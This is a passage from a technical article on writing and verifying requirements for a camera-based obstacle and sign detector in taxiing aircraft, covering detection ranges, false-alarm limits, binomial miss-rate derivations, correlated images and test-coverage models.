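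Alternatively, they could keep the lens and slow the aircraft down. The obstacle is 20 pixels wide at 41.6 metres. To have 1.2 seconds for detection and still stop within that distance, the aircraft would have to taxi at no more than about 16 knots. Peleska and colleagues similarly restrict their driverless freight trains to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection at higher speeds.

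### Weak and corrected wording

With these numbers, the developers can start to replace "detect obstacles". Several versions that look more precise are still hard to test.

| Weak wording | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The component shall detect small obstacles in time for the aircraft to stop. | "Small" has no value, and the time depends on speed, pilot and brakes. | Give a size in metres, a maximum speed and the distance by which the alert must sound. |
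| The component shall detect obstacles less than 85 metres away. | A component that first reacts at 20 metres could pass. | Require the alert before the obstacle is 66.2 metres away. |
| The component shall detect obstacles 0.5 metres wide. | A plank lying flat qualifies. If it is 2 centimetres thick, its edge is 0.4 pixels high at 85 metres. | Give a minimum height as well as a minimum width. |
| The component shall detect obstacles in good visibility. | A grey box on grey concrete may be nearly invisible on a clear day. | Give a minimum visibility and a minimum contrast. |

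A full version of the constructed requirement might read as follows.

On a straight, level taxiway 15 metres wide, at ground speeds up to 15.43 metres per second, the component shall output an obstacle alert before the distance from the aircraft's nose to the obstacle falls below 66.2 metres, under these conditions:

- **Object class:** any solid, stationary object.
- **Minimum size:** the visible part is at least 0.5 metres wide and 0.5 metres high, as seen from the aircraft.
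- **Distance band:** the object stays in view from 85 metres to 66.2 metres.
- **Position:** the object stands on the pavement, no more than 7.5 metres from the centreline.
- **Visibility:** daylight, no rain or snow, and a visibility of at least 1,000 metres.
- **Contrast:** the object is at least 20% brighter or darker than the pavement around it, measured from close by.
- **Latency:** the alert follows within 0.1 seconds of the last image needed to confirm the object.
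- **Permitted output:** "obstacle", with a bearing accurate to 2 degrees. The component need not name the object, and shall never report that the way is clear.

A project would probably number the alert, latency and output requirements separately, so that each test traces to one requirement. It would also specify the permitted miss rate, because no network will produce the alert every time.

Visibility and contrast need separate values because haze reduces contrast with distance. If *C*₀ is the contrast close to the object and *V* is the visibility, the contrast at distance *d* is roughly *C*₀ × e^(−3*d*/*V*). With a visibility of 1,000 metres, an initial contrast of 20% falls to about 15% at 85 metres. With a visibility of 200 metres, it falls to less than 6%. Measuring contrast close to the object lets testers set the contrast on the ground with a light meter, regardless of how the weather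 affects the image.

The latency limit lets developers check the timing on the aircraft's hardware separately, even though a late alert already breaks the requirement. If an alert comes late in a taxi test, they can then tell whether the network was slow to recognise the object or the computer was slow to process the images.

The component must not report a clear path because pilots could misread the absence of an obstacle report. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén discuss systems that give pilots an enhanced view of the runway in haze. Pilots must not take an enhanced image that shows no obstacle to mean that nothing is in the way. The same caution applies to the taxiing aircraft because its component ignores anything outside its listed conditions.

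### What counts as an obstacle

The constructed requirement deliberately uses a broad object class, defined by a size limit rather than a list such as people, vehicles, suitcases and traffic cones. A list is easier to test, because testers can collect images of every item and show that none is missing. But the developer could cover the whole list without ever testing a ladder, which is just as solid as a suitcase. A size limit includes the ladder, although testers can only sample the objects it covers. They can still use a list to choose that sample.

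A broad class also means the component need not classify what it finds. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to land. Whether the network can tell a car from a fire truck on the runway matters little, because misclassifying an obstacle is better than missing it. Classification matters a great deal earlier in the approach, because the network must not mistake a motorway for the runway.

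Classification matters for Pai's system too, since a No Entry sign requires a different response from other signs. Pai therefore counts a detection as correct only if both the bounding box and the class label are right. If the taxiing aircraft's developers used this rule, a component that labeled a suitcase a "cone" would fail the test even if it warned the pilot in time.

Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, makes the size limit ambiguous. A sign may hide all but half a metre of a parked luggage cart, or all but its handle. The constructed requirement applies the limit to the visible part, so the component must detect the cart in the first case but not the second. An object that does not come into view until it is 50 metres away is outside the requirement. No camera could have given the pilot enough warning, but the aircraft can still hit the object.

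An object just below the size limit can look as large as a more distant object at the limit. At 68 metres, an object 0.4 metres wide is as wide in the image as the 0.5-metre obstacle at 85 metres. A component that reliably finds the larger object will often react to the smaller one, and it would be odd to penalise it for warning the pilot about an object of that size. The developers can add a band in which an alert is optional, for example from 0.3 to 0.5 metres. Testers then count neither an alert nor a missing alert as an error for objects in that band.

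An alert for an object less than 0.3 metres wide would count as false. The component therefore needs a rough estimate of distance, because an object 0.2 metres wide at 34 metres appears 9.8 pixels wide, the same as an object 0.5 metres wide at 85 metres. On level ground, the point where the object meets the pavement helps with this estimate, because it appears further below the horizon when the object is closer. If the camera is 3 metres above the taxiway, that point is 59 pixels below the horizon for an object at 85 metres and 147 pixels below it for one at 34 metres.

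### A matching limit on false alarms

The constructed requirement restricts only what the component may miss, so a component that sounds the alert all the time would satisfy it perfectly. Developers therefore need a second requirement for false alarms, such as:

The component shall output no more than one false alert per 100 taxi operations. An alert is false if no object at least 0.3 metres wide and 0.3 metres high stands on the pavement within 100 metres ahead.

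This is stricter than it may sound. In a ten-minute taxi, the camera takes 6,000 images. If the network wrongly reports an obstacle in 0.1% of them, that makes six false detections. Requiring several detections before an alert will remove isolated errors, but the network may report an oil stain as an obstacle in one image after another.

Smaller size limits tend to cause more false alarms, because more stains, shadows and bits of litter then resemble something the component must report. *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Pan, Sotiriadis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in cars. A fast system that monitors the area near the car can catch obstacles the main sensors miss, but it typically raises false alarms. One of the paper's remedies is to take account of the sizes of relevant objects.

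The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. The runway sign detector must have a precision of at least 95%. Precision normally means the share of reported objects that are real, so it falls when false alarms rise. But the network-level requirement defines it as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. Engineers usually call that recall, and it ignores false alarms, so a network could draw boxes all over the image and still score 100%.

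Even the normal definition of precision would work poorly for the taxiing aircraft, because real obstacles are rare. Suppose an obstacle appears once in every 10,000 taxi operations and the component always detects it. With one false alert per 100 operations, there would be 100 false alerts for each real one, so precision would be about 1%. With a limit on false alerts per taxi operation, developers would know more directly how often the component may disturb a crew.

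Pai's derivation covers only scenes that contain a No Entry sign and assumes nothing else in view resembles one. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. Gariel and colleagues recommend separate limits on misses and false alarms, both overall and for particular distances, weather and light. A component might reasonably perform worse in rare, less dangerous situations, but it should perform well when another aircraft is very close.

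### Detection ranges in other systems

A distance of 85 metres would be far too short for a camera used to detect other aircraft in flight. Gariel and colleagues tested such a detector on 379 images in four distance bands, the farthest from 1,115 to 1,500 metres. Its average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms, was 79% overall and lower at longer ranges. They used the bands to divide their tests, and did not derive 1,500 metres as a requirement from the time needed to avoid a collision.

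Pedestrian detection in cars often involves much shorter distances. Some tests of automatic emergency braking use a dummy that steps out from behind a fence while the car approaches at 32 or 48 km/h. At 48 km/h, the car is nearly as fast as the taxiing aircraft, but it stops in 14.8 metres if it brakes automatically at 6 m/s². The aircraft needs 66 metres, mainly because the pilot has to react before it starts braking.

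These tasks are more alike for the camera than their distances in metres suggest. The table converts those distances into widths in pixels, using the taxiing aircraft's camera for every task.

| Object | Distance | Width in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the taxiway, 0.5 metres wide | 85 metres | 9.8 pixels |
| Aircraft with a wingspan of 10 metres, seen head-on | 1,500 metres | 11 pixels |
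| Pedestrian, 0.5 metres wide | 14.8 metres | 56 pixels |

Judged by size alone, the obstacle on the taxiway is about as hard to detect as a light aircraft 1.5 kilometres away. The backgrounds differ, so a few wingtip pixels against the sky may be easier or harder to detect than a box on concrete.

Published results for pedestrian detectors are hard to convert into a range requirement because researchers commonly evaluate the detectors on subsets of the images, for example on pedestrians above a certain height in pixels. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that the current subset-based measures prevent an evaluation suited to the application. If the subset is pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, it includes a person 1.7 metres tall up to 57 metres away with the example camera, but up to 113 metres away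 with a lens of twice the focal length. A car's developer would still have to work out which pedestrians in the subset the car could hit.

### Returning to the safety assessment

If the developers chose the minimum size and contrast themselves, those limits are derived requirements. The safety engineers then have to decide whether the aircraft would still be acceptably safe if the network failed to detect a 0.4-metre toolbox or a grey crate on grey concrete.

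The safety engineers also need to see what the conditions exclude. The requirement covers only stationary objects. If a luggage tug drives towards the aircraft at 5 metres per second, it covers another 28 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. The alert would have to sound at 94 metres, where the component is not yet required to detect anything. The requirement also excludes a truck parked beside the pavement, though a wing may hit it. Something other than the component must protect against these cases, such as the pilot's own lookout or a restriction on where the aircraft may taxi.

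Pai's safety assessment relies on that lookout. It rates a missing or false alert as minor because pilots remain primarily responsible for spotting the signs, and the system adds protection if they are distracted. If pilots trusted the alert and looked out less as a result, that reasoning would no longer hold, even if the component had not changed.

Changes to the design can have a similar effect. Pai moved the step that confirms a detection over several images into the machine-learnt component, and therefore had to revise the analysis of how failures combine. The revision also corrected an error by Dmitriev and colleagues, who had treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alerting function. An alert can fail to sound while every part of the system is available, so Pai lists a missing alert as a separate malfunction, alongside an alert that sounds when it should not. In an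 FAA report on a machine-learning system for runway alignment, Paul, Prince and colleagues likewise use safety assessments at several levels to find failure conditions that arise from the nature of machine learning.

The developers of the taxiing aircraft could also let the component apply the brakes. Without the 3-second reaction time, it would not need to detect the obstacle until it was 19.8 metres away and 42 pixels wide, which would be much easier. But a false alarm would then stop the aircraft abruptly, perhaps with cabin crew standing and another aircraft close behind. Dmitriev and colleagues assign the runway sign detector Level D when it only informs the pilot and Level C when it can warn of a hazard or brake automatically. The developers would need a new safety assessment to determine which DO-178C objectives applied.

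## Setting the permitted rate of missed obstacles

The requirement for the taxiing aircraft specifies the obstacle's size and the distance at which the alert must sound, but it has no permitted miss rate yet. Conventional software does not need one. If the altitude alerter stays silent at a difference of 301 feet, its developers correct the code and rerun the test until it passes. A neural network will always miss some obstacles, so somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable. That limit should come from the safety assessment rather than from the miss rate the network achieves.

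Pai starts from the harm a missing alert could do and derives the share of single images in which an emergency braking system's network may miss a No Entry sign. The same method could work for obstacles, although the numbers would change, because the aircraft approaches them in much the same way and the object grows slowly from one image to the next.

### Why software has no failure probability

A quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of a failure. Safety engineers set it according to how severe the failure's effects would be. For a minor failure, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, Pai uses the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour from FAA guidance for small aeroplanes. The engineers then divide that probability among the system's parts.

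So far, permitted failure rates have been set only for hardware. A circuit board can work today and fail tomorrow, so it makes sense to ask how often that happens. Software doesn't wear out. It gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state, so a wrong output means somebody made a mistake during development. DO-178C therefore relies on thorough development and checking, and deliberately avoids failure probabilities.

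A frozen neural network is just as predictable as other software. Pai obtains a probability from the images instead. The network responds wrongly to some of the images in its ODD, and nobody knows which images the camera will take next. The probability of failure is the combined probability of all the images that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(*x*) over every image *x* to which the network responds wrongly.

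The failure rate depends on the surroundings as well as the network. Suppose a network misses a sign in 5% of daylight images and 20% of images taken at dusk. If 10% of its images are taken at dusk and the rest in daylight, it misses the sign in 6.5% of images overall. At an airport where half the images are taken at dusk, the same network misses it in 12.5%.

The formula would work equally well for ordinary software with a bug, which also fails on some share of its inputs. But developers can remove a bug once they find it, while to correct a single missed sign they have to train the network again, which may change its response to other images. Some misses always remain, which is the practical reason for giving a learnt component a failure probability.

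Pai expects aviation rules to require both a design assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for such components. Published guidance does not yet explain how to turn the objective into a performance requirement, and Pai found no method for doing so in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI. EASA has since released a proposed third issue for comment. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's first proposed AI rules were still awaiting responses to comments in September. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum, lists the kinds of evidence developers need but does not specify how much is enough for a component of a given criticality.

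### A target for each sign

The braking system is meant to keep aircraft from entering a closed area, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction, or straying onto a road. In their 2024 safety assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues considered two failures: the alert is lost without the crew knowing, or the alert malfunctions. They rated both as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

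They then used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. Pai's revised tree starts with a malfunction of the alert and includes these causes:

- The flight warning system, which passes the alert to the crew, malfunctions.
- Some other piece of hardware fails at random.
- The machine-learnt component fails to confirm a sign that is there, or confirms one that is not.

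The fault tree follows standard practice in excluding programming errors in the conventional software. It departs from that practice by including the learnt component, since only hardware failures are normally allowed as basic causes. There is no backup, so any one of these causes is enough to spoil the alert. Their probabilities therefore roughly add up, and their sum must stay within the limit.

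Dmitriev and colleagues allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs missed by the learnt part. This is a tenth of the overall limit, which is 4 × 10⁻³ for an average flight of four hours. They assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so each sign can account for half of the allotment, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this target per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

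### From signs to images

The component has 12 images in which to find each sign. Its post-processing software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, consecutive or not. The component can therefore still confirm a sign that the network misses in 6 images, but not one that it misses in 7.

Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. Pai assumes that *p* is the same for every image and that the images are independent, meaning that a miss in one makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. The number of misses, *M*, then follows the binomial distribution:

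P(sign missed) = P(*M* ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 7 to 12.

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 12 images are misses. For *p* = 0.1, the chance of exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the chances of 8 to 12 misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the target allows. The component's miss rate reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124.

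The rate of missed signs is very sensitive to *p*. If the network missed 20% of images instead of 10%, the component would miss 78 times as many signs. Similarly, a target a hundred times stricter, as might apply if the failure were more serious, would only lower the limit on *p* from 12.4% to about 6.2%. Such a large gain in safety from halving *p* is surprising, and it depends entirely on the images being independent.

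The miss rate also depends on the number of images. If processing takes 100 milliseconds and the component can count on only 11 images but still needs 6 detections, it misses 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs at *p* = 0.1 and no longer meets the target. With a delay of 500 milliseconds and 7 images, it misses 15%. So changing the computer can cause the component to fail its safety target even if the network stays the same.

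### The resulting requirements

Pai turns these numbers into ten requirements. Several state the same limit twice, once for hits and once for misses, so the table combines them.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole component | Miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 |
| Post-processing | Confirm a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images, and do not confirm it after at least 7 misses |
| Network, per image | Miss the sign in at most 10% of images |
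| Network, in 12 images | Miss at most 18.7% |
| Network, on unseen images | Have a generalisation error of at most 0.124 |
| Network, on test data | Miss the sign in at most 10% of images |

The post-processing requirement suits DO-178C well. A programmer can write the code directly from it, and a tester can try all 4,096 possible sequences of 12 hits and misses, each of which has one correct result.

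The network's requirements are statistical. The network's generalisation error is its average loss over all the images it might meet in service. If a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, this is the true miss rate. Nobody can measure that exactly, so developers estimate it from test data. Pai limits the miss rate to 0.1 in the test and the true rate to 0.124, and uses the gap between them to estimate how many test images are needed.

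The limit of 18.7% needs clarification before anyone tests against it. It is the average number of misses in 12 images (1.2) plus one standard deviation (1.04), divided by 12. Two misses in 12 are within the limit and three are over it. But a network that misses exactly 10% of images will miss three or more in about 11% of groups of 12 by chance, and the component will still confirm the sign in nearly all of those groups. If a tester applied the limit to every group, a network that met the per-image requirement would repeatedly fail the 18.7% limit.

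### The earlier values

Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at more lenient values for the same system, with a per-image miss rate of up to 0.19 and confirmation after 5 detections. The component then misses a sign only if it fails to detect it in at least 8 of 12 images. The binomial formula gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for this, which is eight times as high as for Pai's choice and twice the target for each sign.

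A 4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of missing each sign matches the total allotted to a whole flight, before it is divided between two signs. With two signs per flight, the chance of missing at least one would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴. To reach 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign with 5 detections, the network could miss no more than about 17.2% of images.

The match may be a coincidence, because Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. The Poisson distribution is a good approximation when there are many chances for an event and each is unlikely to produce it, but here there are only 12 images and misses are fairly common. Applying it directly to the average of 2.28 misses gives a chance of about 0.25% for 8 or more, six times the binomial result, so they presumably used it in some other way. Pai considers the justification for both values weak.

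### Images that fail together

All of these calculations assume that the images are independent, but the images of one sign are not. The camera takes all 12 in just over a second, during which the aircraft moves about 17 metres and the sign appears to grow by a quarter. The sign's surroundings hardly change, and if the sun is behind the sign in one image, it is behind it in all of them.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. If its per-image miss rate is 0.1, which exactly meets the per-image requirement, the component misses 10% of signs, or 500 times the target.

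Real images fall in between. One model gives each approach its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 0.1. The more the rate varies between approaches, the stronger the correlation between images of the same sign. The table shows results from this model for Pai's component, with 6 detections out of 12 needed in every case.

| Correlation between any two images | Signs missed | Compared with the target |
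|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | a quarter of it |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | just within it |
| 0.1 | 0.81% | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | about 360 times |
| 1 | 10% | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in most data, but it uses up nearly all of the margin. It may be easier to think in terms of hopeless approaches, in which the network misses the sign in every image, for example because of glare or dirt. If all other approaches behave as the binomial formula predicts, the component can meet the target only when no more than about one approach in 6,700 is hopeless. Meeting the target therefore depends much more on these rare approaches than on performance on the average image.

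Whether errors cluster depends on their cause. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, distinguishes two cases. If the network has an isolated flaw, so that changing a single pixel would correct its response, it will probably handle the next image correctly. If it had little training data for the conditions, or if the task is harder in them, it is likely to fail on the next image too. The report recommends reducing clustered errors as far as possible and checking average performance separately in different parts of the ODD, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in one part.

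Variation in the miss rate within a single approach is less of a worry. The sign is smaller in the first image than in the last, so the network will probably miss it more often at the start. If it missed the sign in 20% of images taken at the six most distant positions and in none taken at the six nearest, the average would still be 10%, but seven misses in one approach would be impossible. When images are independent and the average miss rate is 10%, varying the rate across the 12 positions never makes seven misses more likely.

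The miss rate may also drift over the years, perhaps because an airport replaces its signs or the aircraft starts flying to different airports. Pai therefore wants developers to define the ODD carefully and to consider how long the mix of images is likely to stay the same.

### Does the target survive correlation?

Pai accepts that the images are correlated but argues that this does not invalidate the requirements, because the binomial formula is used only to set them. When developers verify the finished component, they must use correlated data and may not assume independence. Pai also argues that random errors are a tolerable worst case, since a component that makes them falls between one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Any component verified to meet the requirements should then meet the safety target.

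This works for the requirement on the whole component, because that requirement is the safety target. If testers run the component on many real approaches and count each approach as one success or failure, clustered errors will show up in the count. Testers will need many thousands of approaches to show that the component misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, but the result will not depend on the binomial formula.

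Meeting the per-image limit does not ensure that the component meets the target, because clustered errors are worse than random errors at the same per-image miss rate. In the extreme case, the network misses exactly 10% of images and the component misses 10% of signs.

A network can also exceed the per-image limit and still be safe. Suppose it always misses the sign in the first five images, when the sign is far away, and always detects it in the remaining seven. It misses the sign in 42% of images, but the component confirms every sign. A project that rejected this network for its per-image miss rate might replace it with a worse one.

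The 0.1 figure is still a useful guide during development, because training runs produce a per-image miss rate long before anyone has enough recorded approaches to test the whole component. A network with a rate of 0.3 probably needs more work. But a developer who tested only on a large collection of separate images would know very little about how many signs the component misses.

If clustering is the problem, more images from the same camera will not help much. Cima and colleagues mention combining the network with sensors that make different kinds of errors. For example, glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar, although radar cannot read a No Entry sign.

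### False alarms

Pai's derivation assigns the whole target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to misses, although in the fault tree the target also covers false alarms. If developers reserved half for false alarms, the limit on the per-image miss rate would fall from 12.4% to 11.1%. Pai's choice of 10% would still be acceptable, again assuming independent images.

The number of detections needed for confirmation affects both missed signs and false confirmations. For each number, the table shows the highest per-image miss rate that meets the full target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. It also shows how often 12 images without a sign would lead to a false confirmation if the network wrongly detected a sign in 10% of such images.

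| Detections needed | Highest per-image miss rate | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 72% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 0.43% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0.054% |
| 7 | 8.3% | 0.005% |

If one detection were enough, the network could miss almost half the images, but the crew would soon switch the system off. Pai considers 5 to 7 detections and reads slightly higher limits from a graph, 17.7% for 5 detections and 8.7% for 7. Direct calculation shows that these limits would exceed the target by about 20% and 26%, so developers should calculate the limit rather than copy Pai's figures.

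Even a false confirmation rate of 0.054% is high, because the component looks for signs during the whole taxi. A ten-minute taxi produces 6,000 images, or 500 groups of 12, so the crew would get a false alert about once every four taxi operations. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 2.5% of images, they would get one about once every 10,000 taxi operations.

Correlation undermines this calculation as well. A No Entry sign on a public road next to the taxiway may cause the network to make errors in all 12 images, every time the aircraft passes. Pai suggests extending the method to cover false detections and wrong classifications by using a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

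The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the aircraft is doing. During taxiing, a false alarm may cause an unnecessary stop. During take-off, it could lead the crew to brake hard from high speed, with a risk of overheating the brakes or running off the end of the runway.

### A miss rate for the taxiing aircraft

The developers have to be careful about whether they count missed obstacles per obstacle or per taxi operation. The sign detector's target is the same either way, because there is about one sign in each taxi operation, but obstacles are much rarer. If one appears in every 10,000 taxi operations, a camera that is switched off misses 10⁻⁴ obstacles per taxi operation and would easily meet a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

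The permitted miss rate should therefore apply to encounters, each of which is one approach to one object. Hitting an obstacle may also be worse than passing a No Entry sign, so the safety engineers would need to make their own assessment. If they settled on the same figure as for the signs, the developers could add this sentence to the requirement:

The component shall fail to output the alert by the required distance in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 encounters that meet these conditions.

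The permitted rate is still an average over all such encounters. Suppose the sun is low behind the obstacle in one encounter out of 100, and the component misses 1% of those obstacles. These misses are only half of the total permitted, so the component can meet the requirement even though a pilot taxiing into the low sun faces a miss rate 50 times the limit.

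## Dividing the requirement into test conditions

The taxiing aircraft's requirement now has a size, a distance and a permitted miss rate, so testers can start choosing test conditions. They have to decide for themselves what the equivalence classes are for camera images, whereas the altitude alerter's classes were obvious from its requirement.

### A coverage model for the taxiing aircraft

They can record the classes in a domain coverage model, the document that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed for training images. In the example below, each factor is something that varies between images, and each condition is one band or category of a factor. Every test object in the example is about as wide as it is high, which keeps the model small.

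| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | small (0.5 to 1 metre), medium (1 to 2 metres), large (over 2 metres) |
| Distance | 66.2 to 70, 70 to 75, 75 to 80, 80 to 85 metres |
| Light | overcast, high sun, low sun behind the camera, low sun ahead |
| Visibility | 1 to 2, 2 to 5, over 5 kilometres |
| Background behind the top of the object | pavement, grass, sky |

There are 17 conditions and 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations, but some of these cannot occur. From a camera 3 metres above level ground, anything shorter than 3 metres lies entirely below the horizon, so small and medium objects never have sky behind them. This rules out 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations and leaves 336. Testers should record a physical reason for every removal. They should keep combinations that may just be uncommon, such as mist with a low sun ahead, because a crew can still encounter them.

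### Five meanings of full coverage

"Full requirement coverage" could mean any of the following. Here a test is one image of one object.

| What the tests cover | Fewest tests | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement, with one linked test | 1 | Somebody wrote a test, and the component passed it in one situation. |
| Every condition | 4 | No listed condition is missing, but each may have appeared only in otherwise easy images. |
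| Every boundary | 2 per limit | The tests include cases at the edge of what the requirement demands. |
| Every pair of conditions | 16 | Any two listed conditions that can occur together have done so in a test. |
| Every possible combination | 336 | No situation that the model can describe is missing. |

Even the last row supports only a weak conclusion if each combination has only one image. In conventional software, one value can represent its whole class because the same code processes every value in the class in the same way. This does not hold for images, since a network that detects one suitcase in low sun may miss another in the same light.

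The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning uses several of these meanings. It calls for an analysis confirming that test cases cover all requirements, for a performance evaluation "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and for test data that cover the whole ODD. "Pairs" could mean the example's 10 pairs of factors, such as size with light, or its 113 possible pairs of conditions, such as small with low sun ahead. The stricter reading, pairs of conditions, is the useful one, since a single image covers all 10 pairs of factors.

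### Covering every pair

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure for any number of conditions, *t*:

*t*-way coverage = number of different *t*-way combinations in the test set ÷ number of valid *t*-way combinations.

Covering all 113 pairs takes at least 16 images, because the four distances and four kinds of light make 16 pairs, and each image can show only one of those. The following set achieves this minimum.

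| Distance | Overcast | High sun | Low sun behind camera | Low sun ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.2–70 m | small, 1–2 km, pavement | medium, 2–5 km, pavement | large, over 5 km, sky | large, 1–2 km, grass |
| 70–75 m | medium, 1–2 km, grass | small, over 5 km, grass | large, 2–5 km, pavement | large, 1–2 km, sky |
| 75–80 m | large, 2–5 km, sky | large, 1–2 km, grass | small, 1–2 km, pavement | medium, over 5 km, pavement |
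| 80–85 m | large, over 5 km, pavement | large, 1–2 km, sky | medium, 1–2 km, grass | small, 2–5 km, grass |

Only one of the 16 images shows a small object with low sun ahead, and the object is at the bottom right against grass. No image shows this combination against pavement, where glare might well hide the object. The 16 images contain at most 160 of the 365 possible combinations of three conditions, and covering them all would take at least 48 images.

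*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two-way to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. That figure is for software failures in general, and a neural network's missed detections may follow a different pattern. The paper also warns that a fault may appear only when more conditions occur together than the tests combine, so testers usually add random tests.

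The taxiing aircraft's requirement applies to encounters, and one approach passes through all four distance bands. The 336 combinations of image conditions therefore come from only 84 kinds of encounter, and 14 well-chosen approaches can cover every pair of conditions. This requires much less taxiway testing, but 14 approaches are too few to demonstrate a miss rate of 2 in 10,000.

### Tests at the boundaries

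The condition "small" runs from 0.5 to 1 metre, so without boundary tests, testers could cover it using only 0.9-metre boxes. The table lists four limits from the constructed requirements for missed obstacles and false alarms.

| Limit | On one side | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Alert required from 0.5 metres | 0.51 metres: alert required | 0.49 metres: alert optional |
| Alert false below 0.3 metres | 0.31 metres: alert optional | 0.29 metres: no alert |
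| Alert due by 66.2 metres | Alert at 66.3 metres: pass | Alert at 66.1 metres: fail |
| Alert false if nothing stands within 100 metres | 0.5-metre box at 99 metres: alert optional | Same box at 101 metres: alert counts as false |

The last row shows a mistake in the false-alarm requirement. A truck 3 metres wide at 150 metres spans 33 pixels, so a good detector will probably report it, and under the requirement that early warning would be a false alarm. The developers should correct the wording so that an alert for a real object on the pavement ahead is never a false alarm, whatever the distance.

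The size tests work differently from those for the altitude alerter. At 85 metres, a 0.51-metre box is 10.0 pixels wide and a 0.49-metre box is 9.6, and testers should not expect the network to change its answer between the two. The 0.51-metre test is mainly meant to include nearly the smallest object the component must detect. The distance row mostly tests the scoring, because testers choose the size of the box but not when the alert sounds. At full speed the aircraft covers 15 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so the clocks that time the alert and the aircraft's position must agree closely.

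*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes edge cases, where exactly one parameter is at its limit, from corner cases, where typically several are. The hardest corner case for the taxiing aircraft is a 0.5-metre box with 20% contrast at the edge of the pavement, approached at full speed in 1,000-metre visibility. The component has to detect this box too, but tests that cover every pair of parameter values may not include it.

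### Tracing the requirement to images

With the conditions fixed, testers can record which images belong to which. A small part of such a trace might look like this.

| Requirement | Conditions | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| OBS-1, alert by 66.2 metres | Small, high sun, pavement | 0442–1641 |
| OBS-1, alert by 66.2 metres | Small, low sun ahead, grass | 0406–0441 |
| OBS-1, alert by 66.2 metres | Small, low sun ahead, pavement | None |
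| OBS-2, false alerts | No object, low sun ahead | 1642–2041 |

The third row is a coverage gap that testers would miss if they only traced the requirement to its images, because OBS-1 has more than 1,200 images overall. The 1,200 images in the first row come from only 100 approaches, with 12 images per approach. Testers should also trace each image back to a condition. An image taken in rain fits no condition, because the requirement excludes rain, so it belongs with the robustness tests.

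### How finely to divide

Aravantinos and Diehl left open how many images per part are too many or too few, but physics is a partial guide. The width of an object in the image changes by a factor of only 1.3 across the four distance bands, but by a factor of 2 within the single size band "small". A "small" object may be 10 pixels wide in one image and 25 in another. The example model therefore divides distance too finely and size too coarsely. With five size bands and two distance bands, it would have 360 combinations instead of 432 and would better separate the easy images from the hard ones.

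Testers can also use test results to adjust the bands. If the network misses 2% of 0.9-metre boxes and 20% of 0.5-metre boxes in the same band, the band is too wide. If two neighbouring bands repeatedly give the same result, testers can merge them and use the images elsewhere.

The number of test images limits how finely the factors can be divided. If a project has 10,000 test images, 336 combinations get about 30 each on average. With 10 bands for every factor, there would be 100,000 combinations, and at least nine out of ten would have no image.

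Testers should set the bands before the final test. Otherwise they could merge a band that fails with a neighbour that passes, and the failure would not appear in the report. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* prohibits developers from changing the number of bins to meet the coverage criterion.

### Averages that hide a weak condition

Suppose the testers collect 30 images for each of the 336 combinations, 10,080 in all, and apply Pai's limit of a 10% miss rate per image. Suppose also that the network misses half of the images that show a small object against pavement with low sun ahead, and 2% of all the others.

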